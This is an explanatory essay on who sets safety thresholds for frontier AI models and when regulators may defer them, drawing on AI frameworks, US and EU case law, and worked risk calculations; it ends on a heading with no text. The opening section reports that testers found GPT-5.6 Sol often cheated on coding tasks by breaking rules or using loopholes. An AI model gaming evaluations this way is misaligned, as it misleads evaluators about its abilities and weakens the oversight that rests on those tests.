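# Regulatory deferral and who sets safety thresholds for frontier AI models

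## What is a safety threshold for an AI model, and what does it mean to defer setting one?

A safety threshold for an AI model is a stated level of computing power, capability or risk at which a duty, a safeguard or a halt applies. Lawmakers and companies write these thresholds mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The duties fall mostly on the developer, the company that trains the model. Many laws and policies require developers to handle dangerous models safely without stating how much danger is too much. A legislature, government or agency defers setting a threshold when it leaves that question for later, either openly or by not acting.

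OpenAI faced such a decision in June 2026, when it was about to release GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had tested Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. Sol often cheated by breaking the rules or using loopholes. METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, roughly level with Anthropic's existing Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Scoring the same attempts as successes gave over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. When METR (2026) excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence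 interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these numbers as robust.

Both readings are defensible. A model that cheats has not done the task, so it is natural to score the attempt as a failure. But the attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so the lower figure may understate its ability. No public rule settled which count to use, or how long a horizon would have to be to block a model's release.

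The closest thing to a rule was OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which sets a High and a Critical level for "AI self-improvement", the ability to speed up or automate AI research. METR judged Sol to be below Critical, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in the GPT-5.6 family below High. METR did provide an outside check, but it used a threshold set by OpenAI and evidence that came partly from OpenAI.

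In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI judged that this fell short of its Critical level for cybersecurity, but conceded that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used". It released Sol in phases with stronger safeguards, starting with a limited preview for a small group of partners at the US government's request.

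### Three kinds of threshold

People use the word "threshold" for different things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's website, cautions that the terms have no universally accepted definitions. The post reports on a meeting of AI, nuclear and aviation experts that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025. Three kinds of threshold matter most for law and policy.

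A compute threshold is based on how many arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP presents "systemic risk". In the United States, Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both figures as proxies for capability. Developers can usually tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, but the threshold becomes outdated because better algorithms, or more computation when answering, can let a model below it match older models above it.

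A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model can do. Under OpenAI's framework, as excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical risk when it gives "novices" (people with only a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating known threats. That help is measured against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development.

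A risk threshold states how much harm, with what likelihood, someone will accept. In the standard example, from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet flying ten million hours a year exactly at that limit would average one such failure per century. Britain's nuclear regulator uses two thresholds. It treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable, and the wide range between them is open to argument.

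Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such a threshold mainly captures whether a harm is possible. The size of the risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as who is trying to misuse it and in what setting. Two models with the same score on a biology test could therefore carry different risks if one is behind strict access controls and the other is free to download. At the Paris meeting, some participants doubted that anyone could yet specify aviation-style probabilities for AI, because the systems are new, they have many uses and there is little accident data. Others replied that nuclear power was also a young industry when people began to discuss its thresholds.

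### Who is covered, and what is acceptable

A threshold can determine coverage (which models and companies a rule applies to) or acceptability (whether the remaining danger is low enough to go ahead). Confusing the two makes the law look more complete than it is. For example, a developer that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has extra duties under the EU's compute threshold, but that threshold doesn't determine whether the developer may release the model.

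In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) discuss thresholds almost entirely as a way to decide what regulation covers, and call them imperfect but necessary. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) commented on the draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* and compared thresholds to speed limits, since 65 miles per hour is no less arbitrary than 66 and governments pick a number anyway. Both are arbitrary, but a speed limit tells drivers what conduct is unacceptable, whereas a compute threshold is closer to the rule on which vehicles need a licence plate. Arnold and Bernardo treat compute as a first filter and recommend adding capability evaluations, because capability tracks risk more closely.

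Governments have mostly decided which AI models and developers their rules cover. The EU uses a numerical threshold, and California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines a category of "large frontier developer". These boundaries will need to change as the technology does, and some details are still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) includes which companies should fall under such policies among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

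SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI regulate the form of safety thresholds but let developers decide, at least initially, how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Code has each company that signs it define its own "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these is itself a limit on risk. In aviation, by contrast, Ziosi and colleagues point out that the FAA, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

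### How companies came to set the thresholds

This division of labour predates the laws. In 2023, METR introduced the idea of a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. The first company piloted one that September. The British government, then preparing the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so. The government also published its own list of good practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, but described the request as part of a flexible approach and said it was not giving the final word. The notes to its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* state more bluntly that the processes "do not represent government policy that must be enacted".

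At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia turned the practice into a collective promise by signing the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to "set out thresholds at which severe risks" would "be deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

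Companies should define the thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". The text gives governments no power to approve the thresholds and does not say who judges when input is "appropriate". "Home government" means that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so a country whose citizens merely use the model has no named role, though a company could treat that country's government as a trusted actor. A later paragraph has companies explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks and whether the framework is adequate. A company must, however, explain how it arrived at its thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

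The following day, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would work out where risks become severe. The governments' task is smaller because they can call a risk severe without saying whether anyone may take that risk. Even under the governments' own plan, companies would still decide whether to release their models.

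Little came of that plan in Paris. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argued that the summit ignored the Seoul promises entirely. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, criticised the programme for leaving out any follow-up on the frameworks companies had promised. Both pieces are polemical, and the OECD and the AI Security Institute did hold their expert discussion of thresholds at the summit. But that discussion produced a list of open questions, including how to measure each kind of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one.

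Meanwhile, companies kept publishing frameworks. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve, nine of which contained capability thresholds, and four more signatories to the Seoul commitments. When California and the drafters of the EU's Code wrote their provisions, a working model of company-set thresholds already existed.

### Four forms of deferral

A public body can put off the question of acceptable risk in four ways:

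- It can postpone a date. The duty already exists on paper and only its start moves, as when a parliament delays a testing requirement by a year without touching its wording.
- It can hand the question to a later process. The ministers in Seoul did this by leaving severe-risk thresholds to proposals due before the Paris summit.
- It can require companies to answer the question themselves, as California does in SB 53.
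- It can stay silent. On Transformer's account, this is how the Paris summit treated the thresholds promised in Seoul.

These forms of deferral differ in what outsiders can use to hold someone accountable. If a rule is postponed, they can still point to its text and new date. If the decision is left to a later process, they can ask its members for results. If a company has to publish its own thresholds, regulators and critics can compare its conduct with them, even if they would have chosen a stricter level. Silence leaves no document and nobody responsible, and it can be hard to distinguish from a considered decision not to regulate.

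Real cases mix the forms. In June 2026, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 assigned the design of a pre-release testing framework to a government group led by the National Security Agency. Developers would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that by August the group had published no criteria and the White House intended to keep the framework secret. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether the group has set a threshold and concealed it, or is using its discretion to choose among lawful outcomes case by case. De Mooy notes that the government can keep its methods secret without concealing the threshold. For decades, the US government has published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that trigger a duty under export controls, while keeping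 its ways of assessing products classified.

Deferral can be a deliberate policy rather than neglect. SB 53 responds to what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The law requires companies to set thresholds and disclose the evidence behind them, which is meant to produce the knowledge a government would need to set a public threshold later.

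The effect of a deferral depends on what the law allows until someone sets a threshold. If developers may release a model unless a rule forbids it, a model like GPT-5.6 Sol can reach the public before anyone sets one. The same delay would prevent the model's release under a law that required approval first.

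## When may a regulator put off a safety decision?

A regulator may usually put off a safety decision unless a law requires it to make one. American courts have worked out the details for federal agencies in disputes over drugs, public land, greenhouse gases and lead paint. People who sue an agency over a delay mostly rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which requires courts to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

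### Legitimate reasons to say "not now"

*The Law of "Not Now"* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2014) starts from the fact that no agency has the money and staff to do everything Congress allows it to do. So an agency has to rank its tasks, and unless Congress has instructed otherwise, it may defer a decision because other work matters more or because the time is wrong.

An earlier draft, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *How Should We Judge Agencies' Decisions "Not to Decide?"*, goes further and argues that an agency choosing when to act may consider things the law would forbid it to consider in the rule itself, such as the president's preferences, pending bills or the effect on jobs. If a statute required an agency to base a safety standard on health alone, the agency couldn't weaken the standard to save jobs, but on this view it could work on a different standard first to save them.

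Sunstein and Vermeule set three limits on this freedom:

- **Deadlines.** If Congress has set a date, the agency must meet it. They allow an exception where the agency cannot finish in time without breaking other legal requirements, such as the APA's procedures.
- **Circumvention.** If a statute requires an agency to decide something, the agency can't refuse because it disagrees with Congress's policy. It may still decide against issuing a rule, but it has to go through the process of deciding.
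- **Abdication.** Even if a statute only permits an agency to regulate, the agency can't keep sending the decision to the back of the queue until the statute has no effect.

A court can tell from the calendar whether a regulator has missed a deadline. To apply the other two limits, it must judge when delay has turned into refusal, and Sunstein and Vermeule concede that political moratoria on new rules raise difficult questions.

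### What the Supreme Court has asked of agencies

The leading case on refusals to act is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas complained to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that nobody had tested or approved the drugs for executions. They wanted the FDA to require warning labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The FDA declined, saying that it doubted it had jurisdiction and that it generally acted in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

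The Court held that judges could not review the refusal. An agency deciding whether to enforce a law has to weigh its budget, its chance of success and its other priorities, all of which it understands better than a court. It also doesn't usually use its power against anyone's liberty or property when it declines to act. Courts therefore presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce, unless Congress has given the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers. The Court found no such guidelines in the drug statute.

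In response to the worry that agencies might neglect their work, the justices said it was for Congress to decide whether courts should police this. They added in a footnote that the presumption might not protect an agency that had "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it amounted to abdicating its responsibilities. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but rejected the presumption. He would have let courts review refusals while giving agencies plenty of room to allocate their resources.

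*Heckler* concerned enforcement against particular conduct. An agency may also fall short of a broad duty, as environmental groups alleged in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). The Bureau of Land Management had to keep certain roadless areas suitable for preservation as wilderness. The groups said it was failing to protect the areas from off-road vehicles and asked a court to make it act.

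The Court ruled against them unanimously, holding that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. The agency had to preserve the land but could choose how, so there was no single missing action for a court to order. Even when a statute requires a specific action by a specific date, a court can order the agency to make a decision but cannot dictate the outcome. The Court's example was a telecommunications law that gave the regulator six months to write rules. A judge could have ordered the regulator to issue the rules promptly, but could not have set their content.

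An AI safety law could easily run into the same problem. If Congress told an agency to keep frontier models from causing catastrophes, a court would probably treat that duty like the duty to preserve wilderness. A court could enforce an instruction to publish a risk threshold within six months, but the agency would still choose the threshold.

In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court went further in limiting the reasons an agency may give for putting off a decision. Private organisations had petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for pollutants that it judges contribute to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. The EPA answered that it had no authority over greenhouse gases and that regulating them would be unwise at the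 time even if it did. It cited scientific uncertainty, the government's voluntary programmes and the president's negotiations with developing countries.

The Court rejected both answers by five votes to four. The EPA could decline to regulate only if it found that the gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation for not making a finding either way. Voluntary programmes and diplomacy did not qualify as an explanation because they had nothing to do with whether the gases cause harm. Uncertainty was a valid reason only if it was so profound that the EPA could not form a reasoned judgement, and the EPA had to say so. The Court sent the decision back and told the agency to base its reasons on the statute, but did not order it to regulate.

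In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia (2007) was willing to assume that an agency with no reasonable basis for deferring must decide at once. But he saw nothing in the statute or in earlier cases that allowed the Court to dismiss the EPA's policy reasons for deferring. His objection matters because much ordinary priority-setting becomes suspect if an agency may defer only for reasons that would also count in the final decision. According to The Regulatory Review, Sunstein and Vermeule acknowledge that the ruling seems to impose this restriction, and say lower courts have struggled to interpret it.

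### When eight years was too long

The EPA lost again in the Ninth Circuit's *In re A Community Voice* (2017), this time over an existing safety threshold. In 2001 the agency had set limits for lead in household dust, including 40 micrograms per square foot of floor. It estimated that these limits would leave a child with a 1–5% chance of reaching a blood lead level then believed to be safe. But the EPA's advisers called the limits insufficient in 2007, and by 2012 the Centers for Disease Control acknowledged there was no known safe level.

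Four health and environmental groups petitioned the EPA in August 2009 to cut the floor limit to 10 micrograms. That October, the agency granted the request for a new rulemaking but promised neither a date nor a particular limit. It consulted scientific advisers and helped to organise a survey, finished in 2015, which indicated that stricter limits were feasible. When the groups and several others sued in 2016, the EPA had still not proposed a rule. It estimated that it might propose one in 2021 and finish it in 2023.

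The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, first had to find that the EPA had a duty to act, because an agency cannot unreasonably delay something it doesn't have to do. It found that Congress had meant the EPA to keep its lead standards up to date, and that the APA required the agency to finish a matter it had agreed to take up. The EPA argued that granting the petition obliged it only to begin a proceeding. The judges replied that, under that reading, an agency could escape review by granting every petition and doing nothing.

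The court used six factors from a 1984 case to decide whether the delay was unreasonable. Judges ask whether the time taken follows a "rule of reason", and whether Congress indicated how quickly it expected action. They tolerate less delay when health is at stake. They also consider the agency's competing priorities and the interests that the delay harms. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding bad faith. By two votes to one, the court gave the EPA 90 days to propose a rule and another year to complete it. The dissenting judge thought that neither the statutes on lead nor the APA required the agency to act.

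The challengers had an unusually strong case because the EPA did not dispute that its standards failed to protect children, and it was asking for years of further delay. In a column for BloombergQuint, Sunstein called the decision a warning that courts may step in when delay threatens health. He also wrote that challengers usually lose and that Congress doesn't usually set deadlines.

This victory gave the EPA a deadline but did not settle the threshold. The EPA issued a new rule in 2019, and some of the same groups sued again, arguing that it was too weak. In *A Community Voice v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled for them, finding that the standards still did not identify all the levels of lead that harm health. By then, almost twelve years had passed since the petition.

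### Why these limits rarely reach frontier AI

Every successful challenge above relied on a statute that required an agency to act. As of early October 2026, Congress has not required any agency to decide how much risk from a frontier model is acceptable. Under the footnote in *Norton*, a delay cannot be unreasonable if the law does not require the action, so no agency can be delaying that decision unlawfully.

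These rules mostly don't reach Congress and the president, who have deferred the decision. No court can use the APA to make Congress pass a law, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the act. If a president orders officials to design a testing framework, as in Executive Order 14409, it is up to the president to enforce the deadline. Executive orders usually include a clause that denies outsiders any right to enforce them in court.

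The APA does not require companies to set thresholds or to explain why they haven't. California's SB 53 leaves the thresholds to developers, so no state agency is late in setting them.

An outside group could still petition a federal agency to use an existing power, for instance over products or exports. If the agency refused to make a rule, *Massachusetts v. EPA* might help the group challenge the agency's reasons. But the group would first have to find a statute that covers the danger, and *Heckler* would protect most refusals to enforce existing rules against a particular developer.

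### The European counterpart

EU law has an equivalent lawsuit, the action for failure to act, under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Member states and EU institutions can sue an institution that breaks the treaties by not acting. They must first formally call on it to act, and if it has not stated its position after two months, they have another two months to sue. A private person can sue only over an act that the institution should have addressed to them or, in some cases, one that would have concerned them directly and individually. A private person who wants a general safety threshold will therefore struggle to bring a case.

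The action works best when a law sets a deadline. EU legislation on biocides, which include disinfectants and pest-control products, required the European Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline and said it needed to assess the impact of the criteria first. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017, nearly four years late.

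In Europe, as in America, vague duties are harder to enforce. When the European Parliament sued the Council in the 1980s for failing to create a common transport policy, the Court of Justice found the general obligation too vague to enforce. But it agreed that the Council had failed to meet a more precise duty to open up transport services across borders.

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A member state could at least argue that a badly outdated figure breached this duty. But that threshold concerns only which frontier models are covered, and the Act sets no date by which the Commission must fix an acceptable level of risk. The lawsuit is also useless against a postponement by the EU's legislature, because a legislature that moves a deadline changes the law rather than breaking it.

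### Should a government wait for better evidence?

Most governments are legally free to wait, so whether they should is largely a policy question. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, popularised the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of weighing the risk of acting too early against the risk of waiting too long.

One reason to wait is that the evidence can be poor. If a regulator had banned models with a time horizon above 100 hours, METR's tests could not have settled whether GPT-5.6 Sol was legal. Rules can also become outdated quickly, as compute thresholds do.

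A standard set too early may be hard to change. The EPA's 2001 dust-lead limits lasted until 2019, although the agency had known for years that they were inadequate. Once companies have organised their work around a standard, changing it takes another round of evidence, consultation and possibly litigation. If the first standard would be badly wrong, a government may be better off having none for a while.

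There is also a political argument for delay. The law professor Sharon Jacobs argues in *The Administrative State's Passive Virtues* that restraint can help an agency achieve a statute's goals, though scholars have mostly treated agency delay as a vice. An agency that acts too boldly may provoke a backlash and lose support that it needs later. It can instead decide one part of a problem and postpone another. America's energy regulator did this when it required utilities to separate the sale of transmission from the sale of electricity in wholesale markets, but postponed deciding whether to require the same in retail markets.

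Jacobs defends only some delays. She wants political caution to affect whether and when an agency takes up a question, but expertise to determine the answer. She also wants agencies to be more open about why they are waiting, though she accepts that this would not prevent every badly motivated delay. Her defence depends on the agency having a statutory goal that it means to pursue in the long run, so it is weaker where a government has not given anyone that goal.

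The main argument against waiting is that people may be harmed in the meantime. In the lead case, children lived with standards that the EPA did not defend as safe while it prepared better ones. Some of the harms that governments fear from frontier AI, such as a biological attack, would be hard or impossible to reverse. A regulator that waited for such a harm to happen would get strong evidence, but too late to prevent that harm.

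Waiting may also fail to produce the evidence. Developers hold much of the information about what their models can do, how often safeguards fail and what happens inside the company before release. A government that waits for strong evidence before regulating, but does not require anyone to supply it, could wait a very long time.

This point was central to a published dispute about "evidence-based AI policy". Bommasani and many co-authors called for such a policy in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) and again in a 2025 article in *Science*. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell responded to calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that evidence is indispensable but warned that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, especially those that are new or hard to measure. They added that the tobacco and fossil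 fuel industries had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They proposed that governments start with regulation that produces evidence, such as registering models, requiring independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers.

The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. In the *Science* article, Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted governments to generate evidence, for example by encouraging testing before release and protecting outside researchers who examine models. The two sides disagree mainly about the burden of proof. If the evidence stays ambiguous, someone who demands strong proof of danger will let the model go ahead, while someone who worries more about neglected risks will still want some restriction. There is therefore a much stronger case for delaying a detailed permanent standard than for delaying a duty to test and disclose.

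### A worked example of waiting

A simple example with invented numbers shows when a temporary measure is better than either waiting or regulating fully. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability *p*. If it is dangerous, it will cause harm worth 100 over the next year. The government has three options:

- It can wait, which costs nothing directly but leaves an expected harm of 100*p*.
- It can impose a full rule, which costs 10 and removes all the harm.
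- It can impose an interim safeguard, which costs 4 and removes 75% of the harm. The remaining quarter adds 25*p*, so the total expected cost is 4 + 25*p*.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Wait | Full rule | Interim safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | 11.5 |

The safeguard has a lower expected loss than waiting when 4 + 25*p* is less than 100*p*, or *p* is above about 5%. It has a lower expected loss than the full rule when 4 + 25*p* is less than 10, or *p* is below 24%. Between those points it is the best of the three. An official who puts the danger at 6% and another who puts it at 20% would disagree if they had to choose between waiting and the full rule, but both should prefer the safeguard.

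The example does not account for learning whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the same choice arises for a second year, with the same costs and harms, and that by then everyone knows the answer. If the government starts with the safeguard, it can impose the full rule in the second year only if it is needed, for a total expected cost of 4 + 35*p*. If it starts with a full rule that it cannot repeal, the total cost is 20 over the two years even if the model is harmless. The safeguard is now the better start for any *p* up to about 46%, rather than 24%. The inability to repeal a rule therefore strengthens the case for a temporary measure, but not for waiting with no safeguard, which is still worse than the safeguard once *p* is above about 5%.

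That calculation assumes that the knowledge arrives whatever the government does. If the knowledge comes only from testing that the safeguard requires, waiting looks worse. The example also assumes that everyone agrees on *p* and on the size of the harm, and that the safeguard works as claimed. A single figure of 100 may poorly describe a harm that is irreversible or has no clear upper limit.

Finally, the example adds up all the costs, regardless of who bears them. Suppose the developer would pay the whole cost of the safeguard but suffer only a tenth of any harm. Its expected cost would then be 10*p* if it waited and 4 + 2.5*p* if it adopted the safeguard, so it would prefer to wait unless the chance of danger was above about 53%. For society as a whole, the safeguard is worth having once that chance is above about 5%.

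## How can a threshold be derived, and where do value judgements enter?

To derive a safety threshold, a regulator or company starts with an amount of harm that people will tolerate and works towards a test that a model can pass or fail. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI set out the core of the method in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The regulator or company first defines a risk threshold, then maps the ways a model could lead to that harm and finds the capability at which the risk would become too high. It also needs an evaluation that can detect the capability, and a margin for error.

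Every step mixes measurement with choice:

| Step | Matters of measurement | Matters of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm | How often it has happened before | Which harms, people and years count |
| Set the tolerance | Which risks people accept elsewhere | How much harm is acceptable, and for what benefit |
| Model the path to harm | Attempts, success rates, deaths per success | Which scenarios to include, and what to assume without data |
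| Translate it into a capability | How far a skill raises the success rate | What to compare the model with |
| Choose an evaluation | The model's results | How closely the test must resemble the real task |
| Add a safety margin | The likely size of the error | Which error is worse |

### Choosing the harm and the tolerance

Deaths are easier to count than discrimination or social disruption, but a threshold that covers only deaths leaves out those other harms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold also needs a period, a territory and a rule about which causes count. A period of twelve months would fit the business year, but it would miss a group that spent several years building a biological weapon with a model's help. The territory may have to be the whole world, because people use these models everywhere. The rule about causes might include an attack by someone who used the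 model but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

The limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. US rules on rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The FAA replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total risk allowed hardly changed, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million, even though the new figure is more than three times each old one.

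Regulators have set tolerances in three main ways. Some look at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. Most seem to copy a figure from another industry or country, which may explain why so many set the tolerable risk of death for any one person at one in a million per year. A few use cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators, for example, estimated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues see a problem with using this method for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

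None of these methods can measure how much risk people should tolerate. Accident statistics can show what risk drivers accept, but not that people who never chose to use an AI model should accept the same risk from it.

### A worked example

Suppose people make 50 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, and each success kills 1,000 people. A model raises the share of attempts that succeed from 0.1% to 0.3%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.05 to 0.15 a year, so the model adds 0.1 successes and 100 expected deaths a year. If the tolerance is 10 added deaths a year, the developer needs safeguards that stop 90% of the added harm.

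The formula is:

share of added harm to stop = 1 − tolerance ÷ (attempts × added success rate × deaths per success)

The answer moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Tolerated added deaths per year | 5 attempts a year | 50 attempts a year | 500 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | None needed | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | None needed | None needed | 90% |

The same model might need no safeguards, or safeguards that let through only a thousandth of the added harm, depending on the estimated number of attempts and the number of deaths tolerated. Multiplying the attempts by ten has the same effect as dividing the tolerated deaths by ten. Better intelligence about violent groups could settle a disagreement about the number of attempts, but how many deaths to tolerate is a value judgement.

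Ten expected deaths a year is also only an average. In this example, it represents a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Tolerating that risk would be lax by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. To meet even the British figure, the safeguards in the example would have to stop 99.999% of the added harm. The comparison is rough, since a tunnel endangers only the people in or near it and an AI model is available around the world.

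Some regulators deliberately treat one large disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same total number of deaths. The Dutch nuclear regulator's formula allows a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people, but only a one in a billion chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000. The permitted probability falls by a factor of 10,000 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of 100. A regulator who took this view of AI would reject the simple multiplication in the example.

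### Turning the tolerance into a test

The tolerance of ten deaths implies a capability threshold. With 50 attempts a year, the model may raise the success rate from 0.1% to 0.12% before it needs any safeguards.

No experiment could measure this directly, because testers can't stage real attacks. Even if they could, they would need more than 400,000 attempts with the model and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.1% and 0.12%.

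Evaluators therefore test parts of the task. Suppose the attack has five independent steps, and an attacker without the model has a 25% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 0.1%. If the model raises the chance at each step to 31%, the overall rate triples to 0.3%. The tolerated rate of 0.12% corresponds to only 26% per step. Small gains at each step multiply, so a model that looks only slightly helpful on every step could still cross the threshold.

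The steps in a real attack vary in difficulty and aren't fully independent. A tester may also have only the model's score on a biology exam, so someone has to judge what that score means for an attacker's chances. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't. These "uplift" studies come closer to measuring what the threshold is about. For a first check, the researchers suggest cheap public question sets, followed by intensive testing by experts if the score is high.

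### What to compare the model with

The example compares the model with a world with no model at all. Developers often measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists, and they may include earlier models or competitors' models in that baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing.

Suppose ten models come out, and each raises the success rate by 0.02 percentage points over the one before. Each adds ten expected deaths a year and so meets the tolerance. Together they raise the rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the same increase that made the single model in the example fail. Comparing each model only with the previous one has allowed ten times the tolerated harm.

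Raman and colleagues think it can be useful to compare a new model with existing ones, but not only with them. They are especially worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can't withdraw. They argue that if each open release became the baseline for the next, the standard would keep getting weaker.

A single model usually poses several risks at once. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers mostly assess risks one at a time in their frameworks and say little about the total. Some established methods let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. It isn't clear whether a lower risk of fraud should be allowed to offset a higher risk of a biological attack, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop the release.

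### Which error is worse?

A safety margin protects against mistakes in all the earlier steps. Suppose tests suggest that the safeguards in the example stop 92% of the added harm, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 96%. The best estimate leaves eight added deaths a year, which is within the tolerance of ten, but the low end of the interval leaves 15, which exceeds it.

Raman and colleagues say a developer can compare either the average or the upper end of the interval with the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend a larger study to narrow the interval. That may take months, and someone has to decide whether the developer can release the model in the meantime. Using the upper end will let fewer dangerous models through than using the average, but it will also hold back more safe ones. Statistics can be used to estimate how often each mistake will happen, but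 not to decide which is worse. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to use a larger margin when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

The Berkeley researchers also recommend erring on the side of safety in other ways. They would generally place the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes severe. For models that a developer plans to release openly, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to human expert ability. They also want some thresholds to apply to the model without its safeguards, because users can often bypass or remove these by further training. Under such a rule, the model in the example would fail even if its safeguards appeared to stop 99% of the added harm.

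### Three decades of reactors without a number

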